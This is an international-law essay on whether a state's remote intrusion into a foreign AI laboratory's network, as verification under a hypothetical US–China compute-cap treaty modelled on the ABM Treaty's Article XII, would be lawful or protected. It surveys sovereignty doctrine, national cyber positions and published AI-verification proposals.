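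Iran declared that NTM should not be interpreted to include information from espionage and human intelligence, and that national means should disappear as the international system developed. China based its objection on international law instead. If someone later showed that a certain kind of spying was lawful, that would weaken China's objection but not Iran's, because Iran's interpretation excludes espionage from NTM whether or not it is lawful.

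The Dutch register records no objections to China's declaration. Israel responded to Iran's, but only on the unrelated question of which regional group Israel belonged to. This lack of objections is weak evidence that other governments agreed. The CTBT does not allow reservations to its articles, so a declaration can at most state how a government interprets the treaty, and other governments had no duty to reply.

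The CTBT cannot enter into force until all 44 states listed in its Annex 2, including China and the United States, ratify it. China has still not done so, according to the CTBTO's *Country Profiles*, and Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023. In September 2025, the CTBT Article XIV Conference's *Draft Final Declaration* described the prospect of entry into force as unclear. The sovereignty wording is therefore not yet in force as a treaty rule anywhere.

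### Clarification or repair

The American government argues in its analysis that the added phrase "creates no additional constraints", because respect for sovereignty is itself a generally recognized principle of international law. The wording supports this, since "including" introduces an example of something the general words already cover. The states that asked for the phrase accepted that form, although they could have asked for "and with respect for the sovereignty of States", which would have looked more like a second requirement.

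Paragraph 37 states the condition without the sovereignty phrase, which also supports the reading that the phrase adds no real restriction. If the phrase did add one, a state that obtained information by violating another's sovereignty could not rely on paragraph 5 to use it, but could demand an inspection based on it. An inspection is the most intrusive thing a party can ask for under the treaty, so the drafters can hardly have intended this.

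However, lawyers usually presume that every phrase in a treaty adds to its meaning. The supporters of the addition had seen more than twenty years of American intelligence collection under the old wording, and would probably not have bargained for the phrase if they had found that wording sufficient. The CFE Treaty supports this reading, because twenty-two members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact had signed it in 1990 with the condition unchanged. The demand for the addition came from governments outside the two alliances, which had never accepted the superpowers' bargain about watching each other, and not simply from having more countries in the negotiations.

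But a government that believes the law protects it may still want the protection spelled out if it does not trust a more powerful state to apply the law. This distrust is well documented in Geneva, but there is little sign that anyone there thought general international law permitted violations of sovereignty. The addition is therefore better understood as clarifying the condition than as filling a gap in it.

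This is only indirect evidence about the 1972 condition. China, Pakistan and Iran were not parties to the ABM Treaty, so what they wanted in 1996 cannot show what Nixon and Brezhnev agreed. The American analysis is stronger evidence because it comes from one of the two original parties and compares the new clause with the old one. After adopting that position, the United States could not easily argue that the 1972 condition had left sovereignty out.

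Neither version of the clause defines what violates sovereignty. The United States and China could both agree that American national means must respect China's sovereignty, while the United States maintained that a satellite or an intercept station in a neighbouring country does respect it and China regarded both as abuses.

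## The case that breaking into an AI laboratory's network is excluded

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the computing power used to train any one AI model, and their verification clause copies Article XII of the ABM Treaty, including its international-law condition. An American intelligence officer in Maryland then logs in to a Chinese laboratory's network with an employee's stolen password. He installs a program that copies the training logs, which record how much computing power each model has used, and sends them to him.

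On the purpose reading, breaking into a laboratory's network is espionage, so the condition excludes it. But many lawyers deny that international law forbids espionage as such, so the case for exclusion is more persuasive if it doesn't depend on such a ban. It can start instead from the principle that excluded the U-2, that a state may not enter another state's territory without consent.

### Where the server is

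The laboratory's computers are in China and under Chinese jurisdiction, even though a private company owns them. Schmitt and Vihul (2017) write in *Respect for Sovereignty in Cyberspace* that a state's sovereignty covers private as well as public computers on its territory.

In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. Terry (2024), in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, applies this to networks, arguing that when a state breaks into a foreign server and copies its data, it exercises its power where the server is located.

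The *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 is closer to verification. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed sailors, and the Royal Navy later swept the channel without Albania's consent. Britain told the International Court of Justice that it had needed the mines as evidence. The Court held Albania responsible for the explosions but still found that the sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty. Britain therefore had no right to collect evidence in Albanian waters without consent, even though it had good reason to suspect wrongdoing. The comparison is imperfect because Britain sent warships into those waters, whereas a network intruder would send only commands.

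The intrusion still looks more like the U-2 than the satellite. GAMBIT photographed the Soviet Union from space, which no state owns, using light that had already left the ground. The training logs are still inside the laboratory, so the officer has to make the laboratory's own computer open, copy and transmit them, all of which happens in China. In this respect he goes further than the U-2, which touched nothing on the ground.

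Satellites also benefit from a treaty that opened outer space to all states, but no treaty has opened foreign networks in the same way. Schmitt and Vihul treat space law as a special exception to sovereignty, which would otherwise have extended above the airspace. If they are right, a state that wants to treat foreign networks like orbit has to show a similar exception for them.

Jensen (2018), in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*, disagrees that there is any such default. He argues that states have adapted sovereignty separately to land, sea, air and space as their practical needs required, and that their practice so far does not rule out all activity on computers in another state. The Department of Defense's *An Assessment of International Legal Issues in Information Operations* (1999) gives a history that partly supports him. The law left the first satellites unrestricted because they looked like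 harmless science and nobody could stop them. It became strict for aircraft, which had proved dangerous in the First World War. The department's lawyers expected the law on network operations to depend in the same way on how much those operations threatened governments in their own eyes.

On that test, an AI laboratory is likely to get the strict treatment. Copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) gives the intruder the model itself, whereas photographing a missile silo does not give anyone the missile. An officer who can reach the training logs may also be able to reach the weights, and the Chinese government would have only his word that he had not done so.

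### An intruder who stays at home

The obvious objection is that nobody crosses the border in a network intrusion. Powers was flying over Sverdlovsk when the missile hit his aircraft, but an intelligence officer can break into a laboratory's network from Maryland.

Terry replies that the operation's starting point is irrelevant, because the intrusion and copying take place on the other state's territory. He adds that local authorities would often need a court order to obtain the same data, which suggests that taking it is a governmental act.

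Australia has argued that a state can violate another's sovereignty without sending a person across its border. In 1973 it complained to the International Court of Justice that fallout from French atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific violated its sovereignty, relying partly on "the mere fact of trespass". The Court dismissed the case on procedural grounds, so this was only one government's claim. Fallout is also a physical substance, while a network carries signals, and not every unwelcome signal is a trespass. Schmitt and Vihul note that a state may broadcast propaganda into another state from space or the high seas without violating its sovereignty. A network intrusion differs from a broadcast because its signals operate a machine that the sender has no right to operate.

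The rule for police is fairly settled. Schmitt and Vihul write that a state violates sovereignty if it remotely searches a computer in another country for law enforcement without that country's consent. According to Jensen, the Tallinn Manual, a restatement of the law on cyber operations, allows a state to collect online data that is available to people on its own territory, even behind a password. If the data is not intended for them, the state needs the other state's consent or a specific rule of international law. A laboratory's internal training logs are plainly not intended for them.

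Verifying a treaty by intrusion resembles police work more than most spying does. The intelligence officer is checking a company's records against a legal limit, as an inspector would, and only the Chinese government may send inspectors into a laboratory in China. The treaty's purpose helps to protect a satellite, but it makes the intrusion look more like an official investigation on foreign soil. A critic can answer that an intelligence officer is not a policeman, and the Tallinn experts did judge spying differently from police work. The critic can also say that the officer is checking the Chinese government's promise, not enforcing a law against the company. That is true, but a satellite can check a promise without searching anyone's files.

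China and Russia have objected even to access by consent. Article 32(b) of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime lets one country's authorities obtain data stored in another without asking its government, if the person entitled to disclose the data agrees. According to Terry, both states rejected the convention because they thought this violated sovereignty. If a company's consent cannot authorise foreign access to its own data, an officer with a stolen password clearly has no authority either.

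### A stolen password and a forged pass

Before laboratories had networks, a state that wanted their records would have sent an agent. He might have shown a forged pass at the gate, photographed the files and hidden a device that went on collecting after he left. An intelligence officer who breaks into a laboratory's network uses a stolen password instead of a forged pass to log in as an employee, and a planted program instead of a hidden device to keep collecting.

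This comparison also weakens the objection about borders. The officer stays at home, but his program runs in a building in China, much as a receiver buried by an agent would have stayed on Soviet land. The objection is stronger if he only logs in, reads a file and leaves nothing behind.

Schmitt and Vihul quote a passage from a standard treatise, the 1992 edition of *Oppenheim's International Law*, listing things that a state may not do without permission. These include flying its aircraft over foreign territory and letting "its agents conduct clandestine operations there". The 1905 edition's shorter list included troops, warships and police, but not aircraft or secret agents. Later editors added examples as methods changed, and treated each as an application of the same duty. Network intrusion could be added in the same way.

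But a treatise is not law, and lawyers still disagree about whether sending an agent breaks international law at all. An analogy with agents therefore can't make the rule for networks any more settled than the rule for agents. Also, if the program counts as an agent, it is not a "technical" means, so the verification clause neither protects nor forbids it. It is safer to argue that the program is equipment, like the buried receiver, and that the condition excludes it because it is on another state's territory without consent.

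### What the Tallinn experts agreed

*Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is the best-known attempt to say how existing international law applies to cyber operations. Nineteen experts wrote it at the invitation of NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Estonia. Rule 4 provides that "A State must not conduct cyber operations that violate the sovereignty of another State."

Rule 4 treats a violation of sovereignty as unlawful in itself, even if the state used no force or coercion. All the experts had to agree on its wording. More than fifty states and international organizations discussed a draft, and Schmitt and Vihul report no meaningful objection to the rule. They are not neutral, since Schmitt directed the project and Vihul was its managing editor. The manual is also not binding. It gives only the experts' opinion of the law as of June 2016, according to its introduction,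 which Jensen, a member of the group, quotes.

The exclusion case is harder to make because Rule 4 does not specify what violates sovereignty. The experts agreed that an operation does so if it causes physical damage or injury in the other state, or stops a computer there from working until someone repairs or replaces it. Some thought only these consequences counted, while others would have included less severe ones but could not agree which. The experts also thought that a state violates sovereignty if it interferes with or takes over another government's inherently governmental functions, even if it causes no damage.

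Under Rule 32 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, although "the method by which it is carried out might do so". The table shows how the manual's experts divided on two methods, according to Jensen.

| How the state copies the data | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely, over a network | Breaks no rule of international law | A few thought it could become unlawful if severe enough |
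| Through a person in the target state who inserts a USB drive | Violates that state's sovereignty | Espionage is an exception to sovereignty |

So for most of the experts, using a program to copy a server's logs could be unlawful if a visitor plugged it in but lawful if an officer sent the same program from Maryland. This is odd, but no odder than the territorial reading's result for the U-2 and GAMBIT. A defender of the majority can answer that legality has always depended on where people and machines are, but that answer is weaker here because the program ends up inside the laboratory in both cases, whereas GAMBIT never entered Soviet airspace.

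### Copying that breaks nothing

The majority's view leads to the other main objection, that copying a file leaves the original in place and the computer working. Schmitt and Vihul concede much of this in *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*. Discussing operations against terrorist groups' websites and accounts on foreign servers, they accept that a state may have a "reasonable argument" that it has not breached territorial integrity if it causes neither physical damage nor a loss of function. That reasoning seems to cover the theft of training logs too.

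Terry thinks this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. An aircraft that flies over a country without permission usually damages nothing, yet nobody doubts that the flight is unlawful. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in early 2023, American officials called it "a clear violation of our sovereignty" without claiming that it had done any harm. In September 2016 Estonia complained that a Russian aircraft had violated its airspace for about 90 seconds. If a violation of sovereignty does not generally require damage, anyone who wants a damage requirement for networks has to show that states have created a special rule. Terry believes they cannot show this, because too many governments reject such a requirement.

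Terry's argument is sound if the ban on overflight is one application of a general rule against acting on foreign territory. It is less convincing if governments made a special rule for airspace because they feared aircraft, as the Department of Defense's history suggests. *Corfu Channel* supports Terry's broader reading, because it concerned ships and the Court's finding did not depend on damage to Albania.

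### Governments that object to any unauthorised access

France was among the first governments to reject a damage requirement. Its defence ministry set out this view in a paper dated 9 September 2019, according to CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)* (2019). Under the French position, quoted in CCDCOE's *Scenario 01*, "any unauthorised penetration" of a state's systems by another state breaches the target state's sovereignty. This would cover copying training logs, because France counts operations that breach only a system's confidentiality, according to Opinio Juris' *France's Declaration on International Law in Cyberspace* (2019).

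French practice is less strict than French doctrine. Lawfare points out that French operations against the criminal phone network EncroChat and the Retadup malware reached systems in many other countries, and would violate those countries' sovereignty under France's own rule. This weakens the French position as evidence of customary international law, but matters less to what France would understand a treaty to mean.

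The African Union took the same view for its 55 members on 29 January 2024. In paragraph 16 of its statement, in CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)* (2024), it declares that "any unauthorized access by a State into the ICT [information and communication technologies] infrastructure" on foreign territory is unlawful, and it expressly rejects any requirement of a minimum level of harm. It argues in the next paragraph that a right to enter networks harmlessly would in practice belong to the few states with the skill to use it, borrowing a phrase from *Corfu Channel* about rights "reserved for the most powerful States".

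Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024) welcomes the African Union's statement as a choice of "pure" over "relative" sovereignty. Terry regards the statement as nearly decisive because it adds so many governments at once. That may be too strong, since the Union's Peace and Security Council, which issued the statement, acknowledged in it that its positions may evolve and encouraged members to publish national statements.

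For an agreement with China, China's own position matters most. China set it out in a paper on sovereignty in cyberspace, which CCDCOE's *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)* (2021) dates to December 2021. The paper provides that "No State shall without permission access the ICT infrastructure of another State". The next sentence forbids "ICT-enabled espionage", including the theft of important data. This closely matches China's 1996 declaration on the nuclear test ban, which treated espionage as an infringement of sovereignty.

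A later sentence in the paper is less clear. It lists "unauthorized penetration" of another state's networks among the acts that may violate sovereignty, then adds words about causing disruption or damage or undermining the state's exclusive sovereign rights. A lawyer could read those words as a requirement, so that penetration alone would not violate sovereignty. But the outright ban on access without permission has no such qualification. The paper also says that applying the principle to particular facts "may require certain contextualization", which leaves Beijing some room to defend its own operations. Beijing may need it, since Terry describes China and Russia as well known for massive cyber espionage.

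A newer Chinese text leaves the point open. The Chinese foreign ministry's *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (22 July 2026) asks countries to respect one another's "digital sovereignty". It opposes sabotage of critical infrastructure, including in defence science and technology, but does not mention unauthorised access or espionage. It neither repeats nor withdraws the 2021 ban.

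CCDCOE lists Canada, Germany and the Netherlands as expressly endorsing the Tallinn Manual's view of what violates sovereignty, and the Czech Republic, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland as following it to some extent. Like France, most of these states accept sovereignty as a rule of international law, but they disagree with France about whether a harmless intrusion breaches it.

### More than the absence of a ban

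The case for exclusion does not depend on settling all of this disagreement, because the condition requires each state to act "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles". A method can conflict with a principle, and so breach the condition, even where no detailed rule forbids it.

This matters because the British government, which denies that sovereignty is a rule, still accepts it as a principle. Two American military lawyers, Gary Corn and Robert Taylor, hold a similar view. Schmitt and Vihul quote them as accepting that states conducting cyber operations "must consider the sovereignty" of the states where the computers are. Someone who holds this view can say that general law does not forbid the officer's intrusion, but would find it harder to say that the intrusion is consistent with a principle he recognizes. The condition would then make consistency with that principle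 a treaty obligation.

This argument has limits. A state could fulfil a duty to consider sovereignty and still intrude, and a principle with no definite content is difficult to breach. "Consistent with" usually means only "not in conflict with", and nothing suggests that the negotiators of 1972 chose "principles" to contrast with "rules".

*Lotus* provides a better argument for requiring more than the absence of a ban. The Court held that within its own territory a state may generally do what no rule forbids, but that it needs a permissive rule to act in another state's territory. The officer would therefore have to point to such a rule, and the obvious candidate is a custom of tolerating espionage. States spy often enough, but custom also requires them to believe they are entitled to do it. Quincy Wright, whom Schmitt and Vihul quote, thought the practice came with "a sense of wrong". Governments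 caught hacking foreign companies seldom defend it as a right.

The words "generally recognized" also weaken the case for exclusion. Nearly every government recognizes a duty to respect territorial sovereignty, but governments do not generally agree that copying files from abroad violates it. The Soviet argument that satellite espionage was unlawful interference had the same weakness. But a satellite is outside the other state's territory, so its operator needs no permission. If the officer is acting in China when his program runs there, he does need permission and probably has none. If he is acting only in Maryland, the textual argument gives the case for exclusion little support.

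The non-interference duty supports exclusion however that question is answered. If the program were a protected means of verification, Chinese cyber-security officials who found it would have to leave it running. They could not order the laboratory to delete it or to change the stolen password, since either would interfere with American verification. It is very hard to imagine a government agreeing to this, just as it is hard to imagine the Soviet Union agreeing to leave a recorder clamped to its cable. The argument shows only that the clause would not protect the program. It does not show that the officer broke international law by installing it, since China could be free to remove it either way.

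## The case that breaking into an AI laboratory's network is allowed

A lawyer defending the American officer who copied the Chinese laboratory's training logs would argue that international law has no rule against what the officer did. The lawyer would admit that the officer committed a crime in China, because nearly every country punishes people who break into computers, just as it punishes spies. But the condition refers to international law, not Chinese law.

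### Spying is not unlawful in itself

CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage* reports that lawyers have traditionally regarded peacetime espionage as unregulated by international law. Rule 32 of the Tallinn Manual applies the same view to espionage by computer, and most of the manual's experts saw nothing unlawful in remote copying like the officer's.

That view covers him only if he damages nothing. The same experts held that an espionage purpose does not by itself make an operation lawful. If his program crashed the laboratory's servers and ruined a training run, he could not defend the damage by saying he had only wanted to read the logs.

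The target is a private company, and governments have tried to restrict theft from companies in particular. In 2011 the United States said it would help build an international environment that "recognizes such acts as unlawful and impermissible", which suggests that it did not think one existed yet. In September 2015 the United States and China each made a commitment about such theft. Two months later the G20 countries declared that no state should steal trade secrets by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

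Those last words help the defence because they limit the G20 restriction to theft for commercial gain, and the officer copied the logs to check a treaty. According to CCDCOE, the prevailing opinion is that customary law does not contain even this narrow ban. Lawyers also disagree about whether the World Trade Organization's rules on intellectual property protect trade secrets against a foreign state.

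But the distinction is hard to enforce. Training logs show how a company built its model, so they would be valuable to an American competitor. If an American company later adopted the Chinese laboratory's methods, Beijing would have good reason to doubt that verification was the intrusion's only purpose.

### The British denial and the American reservation

In *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century* (May 2018), the British Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, became the first British minister to set out his government's view on the record. He rejected some lawyers' argument that interfering with another state's networks without consent violates its territorial sovereignty, saying "there is no such rule as a matter of current international law". On the British view, the law forbids a hostile operation below the level of force only if it amounts to intervention, meaning coercing another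 state in matters it is entitled to decide for itself.

A later Attorney General, Suella Braverman, repeated the position in *International Law in Future Frontiers* (2022) and gave examples of intervention, such as shutting down hospital computers or changing an election result. She contrasted coercion with states' "routine and legitimate information-gathering". Copying training logs does not force Beijing to do anything, so it seems to be permitted under this distinction. But Braverman did not say whether legitimate information-gathering includes breaking into computers.

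The condition refers to "principles", and Britain still accepts sovereignty as a principle, so an operation might have to be consistent with sovereignty as well as with the rule against intervention. Braverman called sovereignty and non-intervention "two sides of the same coin". If sovereignty restricts states mainly through the rule against intervention, an operation that respects the rule is probably consistent with sovereignty too.

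The American position is more guarded. Paul Ney, the Defense Department's general counsel, set it out in a March 2020 speech later published as *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations* (2020). His department did not find enough consistent state practice, followed out of a sense of legal obligation, to conclude that customary international law generally prohibits operations in foreign networks without consent. He added that international law does not prohibit espionage in itself, "even when it involves some degree of physical or virtual intrusion into foreign territory".

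That sentence permits more than the Tallinn majority did, which thought it unlawful to send someone into the country with a USB drive. The words "in itself" keep it from excusing the U-2 flight, which the United States never defended as lawful, because a spy plane breaks a separate rule about airspace. Those words also leave open whether a network intruder breaks a separate rule about territory.

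Ney said his department had applied this view when reviewing actual military operations. This helps the defence because customary law depends partly on what states believe the law allows, and governments rarely explain the legal basis of their hacking. But he said only that the view "shares similarities" with Britain's, and he did not deny that sovereignty is a rule. Lawfare cautioned that he might not have been speaking for the whole government. Just Security considered his position a departure from the emerging consensus, but nuanced enough to allow further discussion.

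The United States largely removed Lawfare's doubt in a 2021 statement to the UN. It wrote that there is "no absolute prohibition" on remote operations against computers in another state, perhaps most clearly when the operation has little or no effect there. It also accepted that some operations without consent could break international law even if they fell short of intervention. In 2023 Ney's successor, Caroline Krass, repeated that states must take one another's sovereignty into account (Department of Defense, *DOD General Counsel Remarks at U.S. Cyber Command Legal Conference*, 2023).

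In April 2024, the State Department's acting legal adviser described Britain as the only state to deny that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace (Visek 2024, *International Law and Cyberspace*). He said the United States "continues to study" exactly when a cyber operation violates sovereignty. One of his predecessors had described the question in much the same way in 2016. US agencies continued their cyber operations during those eight years, so the government is probably comfortable leaving the question unanswered.

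Neither government appears to have changed its position since. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, which summarizes a survey of the allies' positions at the beginning of 2026, reports that Britain still treats sovereignty as a guiding principle, with some American support, while most allies treat it as a rule.

Another argument in Krass's speech suits verification particularly well. The ban on intervention protects matters that a state may decide freely, and she pointed out that these depend partly on what the state has promised others. If China signed a limit on computing power, the size of its training runs would become a legitimate American concern. This is a good answer to a charge of intervention, but it does much less to justify the break-in, because a bank with a legitimate interest in a customer's finances still may not enter his house to read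 his accounts.

### A harmless intrusion

The defence can also rely on states other than Britain. By 2024 more than thirty states had published views on the subject, and Visek found that most of those that accept a rule of sovereignty judge an operation by its effects. Germany disregards negligible physical effects and minor loss of function. Canada considers how much an operation disrupts the economy, essential services and public safety. New Zealand says that territorial sovereignty does not forbid "every unauthorised intrusion into a foreign ICT system".

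The officer has probably done nothing unlawful under these tests. The laboratory still has its logs, its computers still work, and nobody outside the building has noticed anything. A lawyer could therefore accept that sovereignty is a rule and still argue that this intrusion did not break it. That is a better defence than the British one, which works only if the court, or more likely the Chinese foreign ministry, accepts a position that only one government holds.

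Visek writes that there is "general agreement" that an intrusion must reach a threshold of harm to be unlawful, and he attributes the stricter view to "a few States". "A few" understates the number, because he includes the African Union, which has 55 members. In its 2021 paper, China also says that access without permission is prohibited, whatever the effects. The defence can therefore claim only that governments disagree about whether harmless intrusion is lawful.

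Disagreement about the law may be enough for the defence, because the condition refers to "generally recognized" principles and a ban on harmless copying is not generally recognized. But this argument works only if a state may do whatever no recognized principle forbids. Under *Lotus*, a state has that freedom only on its own territory, so the defence has to show that the officer acted in Maryland.

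### From Maryland and from orbit

GAMBIT's operators worked in the United States and sent radio commands to a satellite, which photographed the Soviet Union without entering its airspace. Similarly, the officer in Maryland sends commands without himself or any vehicle of his entering China. He uses a public network to which the laboratory chose to connect its computers.

Governments do not ask permission every time a signal crosses a border, and the internet could hardly function if they did. The American statement of 2021 accepts that the internet's design may lead to "some encroachment on other sovereign jurisdictions". Braverman likewise wanted to protect legitimate everyday activity that crosses many borders "millions of times a second". The defence argues that if sending a signal across a border is not an entry, the officer who sends it has not entered the other state's territory.

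A radar satellite sends pulses to the ground and records the echoes, and governments have not generally treated this as trespass. A state can therefore direct a signal at another state's territory, and learn from what comes back, without being legally present there. This weakens the critics' objection that the officer sends something in, whereas a camera only receives light.

The intrusion differs from radar, which can observe a roof without anyone's permission. The officer got the logs from the laboratory's server only by using a password to pose as an employee, and his program then kept running on the laboratory's own processors.

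Missile telemetry shows the same difference. An analyst decoding an encrypted Soviet signal worked on his own government's computers, after the signal had left Soviet territory, whereas the officer got past the security on a computer system inside China. The satellite argument would be a good defence if the officer had intercepted the logs after they left China, but it would be a weaker one for logging in to fetch them.

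### What the victims did

Ney also relied on state practice. He argued that many states' silence about "countless publicly known cyber intrusions" ruled out any common view that all such operations are unlawful. The argument is strongest if even governments that responded angrily did not allege a breach of international law. Two well-documented cases fit this pattern fairly well.

In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking a trade union and five American companies, including Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. The charges included economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, which are crimes under American law. China called the accusations fabricated. The dispute led to the commitment of September 2015, which the United States would have had less need for if it had thought international law already forbade the thefts.

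The second intrusion became public in December 2020. Russia's foreign intelligence service had hidden malicious code in an update to widely used network-management software from the American company SolarWinds. According to the White House, the intruders compromised nine federal agencies and about a hundred companies. In April 2021 the United States publicly blamed the Russian service, expelled ten members of Russia's diplomatic mission and imposed sanctions. Russia denied responsibility.

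The executive order behind those sanctions listed Russia's "malicious cyber-enabled activities" separately from its violations of "well-established principles of international law, including respect for the territorial integrity of states." This suggests that American officials did not regard the hacking as a violation of territory, which could support the officer's defense. It is only weak evidence of their legal view, however, because the order covered many complaints besides SolarWinds.

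The penalties do not imply an accusation of breaking international law either. Sanctions and expulsions are acts of retorsion, meaning unfriendly measures that a state may take whether or not the other side broke the law. Braverman made this point about British responses to Russia and China. An indictment for hacking enforces national law, as did the Soviet conviction of Powers for espionage.

Other victims have mentioned international law. In October 2018 Britain and the Netherlands accused Russian military intelligence of operations against the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the World Anti-Doping Agency, among others. The British Foreign Secretary spoke of a Russian desire to operate "without regard to international law or established norms", and the Dutch government said that such activities undermined the international rule of law. Neither government explained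 which operation had broken which rule. Russian officers had also travelled to The Hague with their equipment for the OPCW operation, so the case does not show how the Dutch would have viewed an intrusion carried out remotely from Russia.

Silence is also a poor guide to what a government believes. A victim may keep quiet to avoid revealing how it detected the intruder, or because its own agencies do the same thing. Ney's argument partly avoids this problem because he used silence only to deny that states had agreed on a prohibition. Silence would not support the stronger claim that they had agreed on a right to intrude.

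After 1972 the two superpowers treated satellite photography as a right. Neither expelled diplomats or brought charges over the other's photographic satellites, and both signed further treaties that protected them. Governments caught in a foreign network usually deny it, and the victims name them, charge their officers and sanction their agencies. States have always treated spies in much the same way. As with spying, no clear rule prohibits these intrusions, but states have not accepted them as the superpowers accepted satellites.

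### Useful to the people designing AI agreements

Some recent proposals for verifying an AI agreement expect governments to use intrusion. The fullest is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that sets out six largely independent ways to check how states use large numbers of AI chips. The sixth is national intelligence, "including via human, cyber, and signals intelligence".

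Network intrusion is appealing because a state could do it without the other side's cooperation and without waiting for new hardware. Third countries could also benefit, because they might trust the United States and China to watch each other. The paper notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies. It argues against having an international body do the spying, because that would expose states to new risks, whereas national spying already happens.

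Baker and colleagues also list the drawbacks. Intelligence is more adversarial than the other methods, its results would be hard for third parties to check, and nobody knows how well it would work. A violator could confine a secret project to a few carefully vetted people. As AI systems take over more of the engineering, there may also be fewer people to recruit or watch.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose fitting AI chips with a secure processor that can prove what the chip has done. They expect governments to "nonetheless task their intelligence agencies" with looking for cheating. Agencies might watch a rival's AI researchers for sudden changes in behaviour, search satellite images for unexplained buildings, or try to penetrate the rival's intelligence services and armed forces.

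Both papers argue that intelligence would be useful, but neither relies on a claim that breaking into networks is lawful. Baker and colleagues call intelligence "precedented", which describes what states have done. One precedent that Aarne and Petrie mention is Operation Outside the Box, in which Israel bombed and destroyed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007. Israeli intelligence had found the site, but no inspector had seen it before the attack. The operation shows how much intelligence can discover, but it is poor evidence that verification stayed within the law.

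Some proposals rely less on intelligence. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) emphasise data centre inspections, chip tracking, employee interviews and whistleblower programmes. These methods all need some cooperation from the monitored state, so they raise fewer questions about trespass.

### Lawful and still unprotected

Even if the defence is right that the officer has broken no rule of international law, the clause copied from Article XII protects only a national technical means of verification. If the intrusion is not one, China has not promised to leave it alone and may delete the program, just as the Soviet Union could have removed the recorder from its cable.

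The officer's lawyer might argue that the program fits the term "national technical means" because it is technical equipment that a state uses. But this reading causes a serious problem under paragraph 3, which bans deliberate concealment and which SALT II applied to some encrypted telemetry. If breaking into a laboratory were a protected method, encrypting the training logs or disconnecting the server from the internet could violate that ban.

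The paragraph's exemption for current construction practices would not help the laboratory, because it does not mention computer security. Even if the exemption were read generously enough to protect existing security measures, improving them would be risky.

No government worried about AI is likely to want that. Scher and Thiergart include protecting model weights from theft among the tasks states need to start early. Baker and colleagues choose methods that keep models, data and code away from unauthorized people, but they also include cyber intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with that aim. A laboratory cannot leave a gap in its defences that admits only treaty verifiers. Criminals and other governments would look for the same gap, and a security team that found an intruder could not reliably tell whether it was a verifier.

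The two governments could agree on a better arrangement. China might let American officials read certain logs through a special account, or both sides might approve the devices that record traffic between chips, as Baker and colleagues suggest for one of their other methods. The parties could then protect the connection, because each would know what it was and what information it provided. But it would not be an intrusion, because China would have consented to it.

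Without such consent, even the strongest version of the defence only leaves the United States free to try to break in. The clause would not stop Washington from acting on what the officer found. But Washington could not rely on his access to verify the agreement, as the negotiators of 1972 relied on satellites, because the laboratory could cut him off with a routine security update without China breaking any promise.

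## Seven ways of watching one AI laboratory, judged under each view

In the imagined agreement, the United States and China cap the computing power used for training and copy Article XII of the ABM Treaty. The table lists seven ways American officials could check on a Chinese laboratory without China's consent if they suspected it of breaking the cap, and shows how each is judged under each view. The judgments would be the same if Chinese officials suspected an American laboratory.

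"Allowed" means only that the condition does not exclude the method. "Not covered" means the method is not a national technical means (NTM), so the condition does not apply to it. On the open reading, the governments of 1972 left the line undefined, so its column relies on today's general international law.

| Method | Territorial reading | Purpose reading | Open reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of the data centre | Allowed | Allowed, if only for verification | Allowed |
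| Radio interception from outside the country | Allowed | Disputed | Probably allowed |
| Cable tap on the high seas | Allowed, on a strict view | Excluded | Probably allowed |
| Recruited engineer | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Remote access that only copies compute logs | Disputed | Excluded | Disputed |
| Remote access that leaves software behind | Probably excluded | Excluded | Disputed |
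| Device secretly fitted on site | Excluded | Excluded | Probably excluded |

### Watching from outside China

Satellites do best in the table, but they would reveal much less than they did in 1972. A photograph could show the missile launchers that the Interim Agreement limited, but it cannot show how many calculations went into a model. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite and aerial images, including infrared ones, as a supplement to other methods. Such images could help to find an undeclared data centre, but a state could put one underground or in a disguised building. Scher and Thiergart would rather track AI chips than search for secret data centres, partly because developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites.

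On the purpose reading, a satellite meets the condition only while it is used to verify compliance with the agreement. That limit was already hard to apply to missile silos, and it would be no easier to apply to an AI laboratory, because an image showing where the laboratory keeps its chips could be used for either verification or targeting.

Radio interception from a ship or a willing host country intrudes on nobody's territory. The purpose reading is harder to apply, because Moscow accepted the interception of missile telemetry in 1979 but Russia later called intercepting communications espionage. A laboratory has no real equivalent of telemetry. Most of what it sends by radio is probably messages and ordinary data traffic, and intercepting those would be espionage on Russia's view. The answer might change if the laboratory's power meters sent their readings over a satellite link, since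 those, like telemetry, would be measurements from a machine.

A cable tap on the high seas also enters nobody's territory, so a strict territorial reading allows it. The old dispute over the width of the territorial sea would not affect this, because the United States has claimed twelve nautical miles since 1988, as China does. Ownership of the cable might complicate the answer, however. The cable in the Sea of Okhotsk was a Soviet military line, whereas a laboratory's traffic may pass through a commercial cable owned jointly by companies from several countries. A rule against touching the other side's equipment would then protect those companies more than it protected China.

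General law probably allows a cable tap, since no generally recognized rule clearly forbids one that leaves the cable working. The purpose reading still excludes it, because the tap secretly copies private messages.

### Getting inside the laboratory

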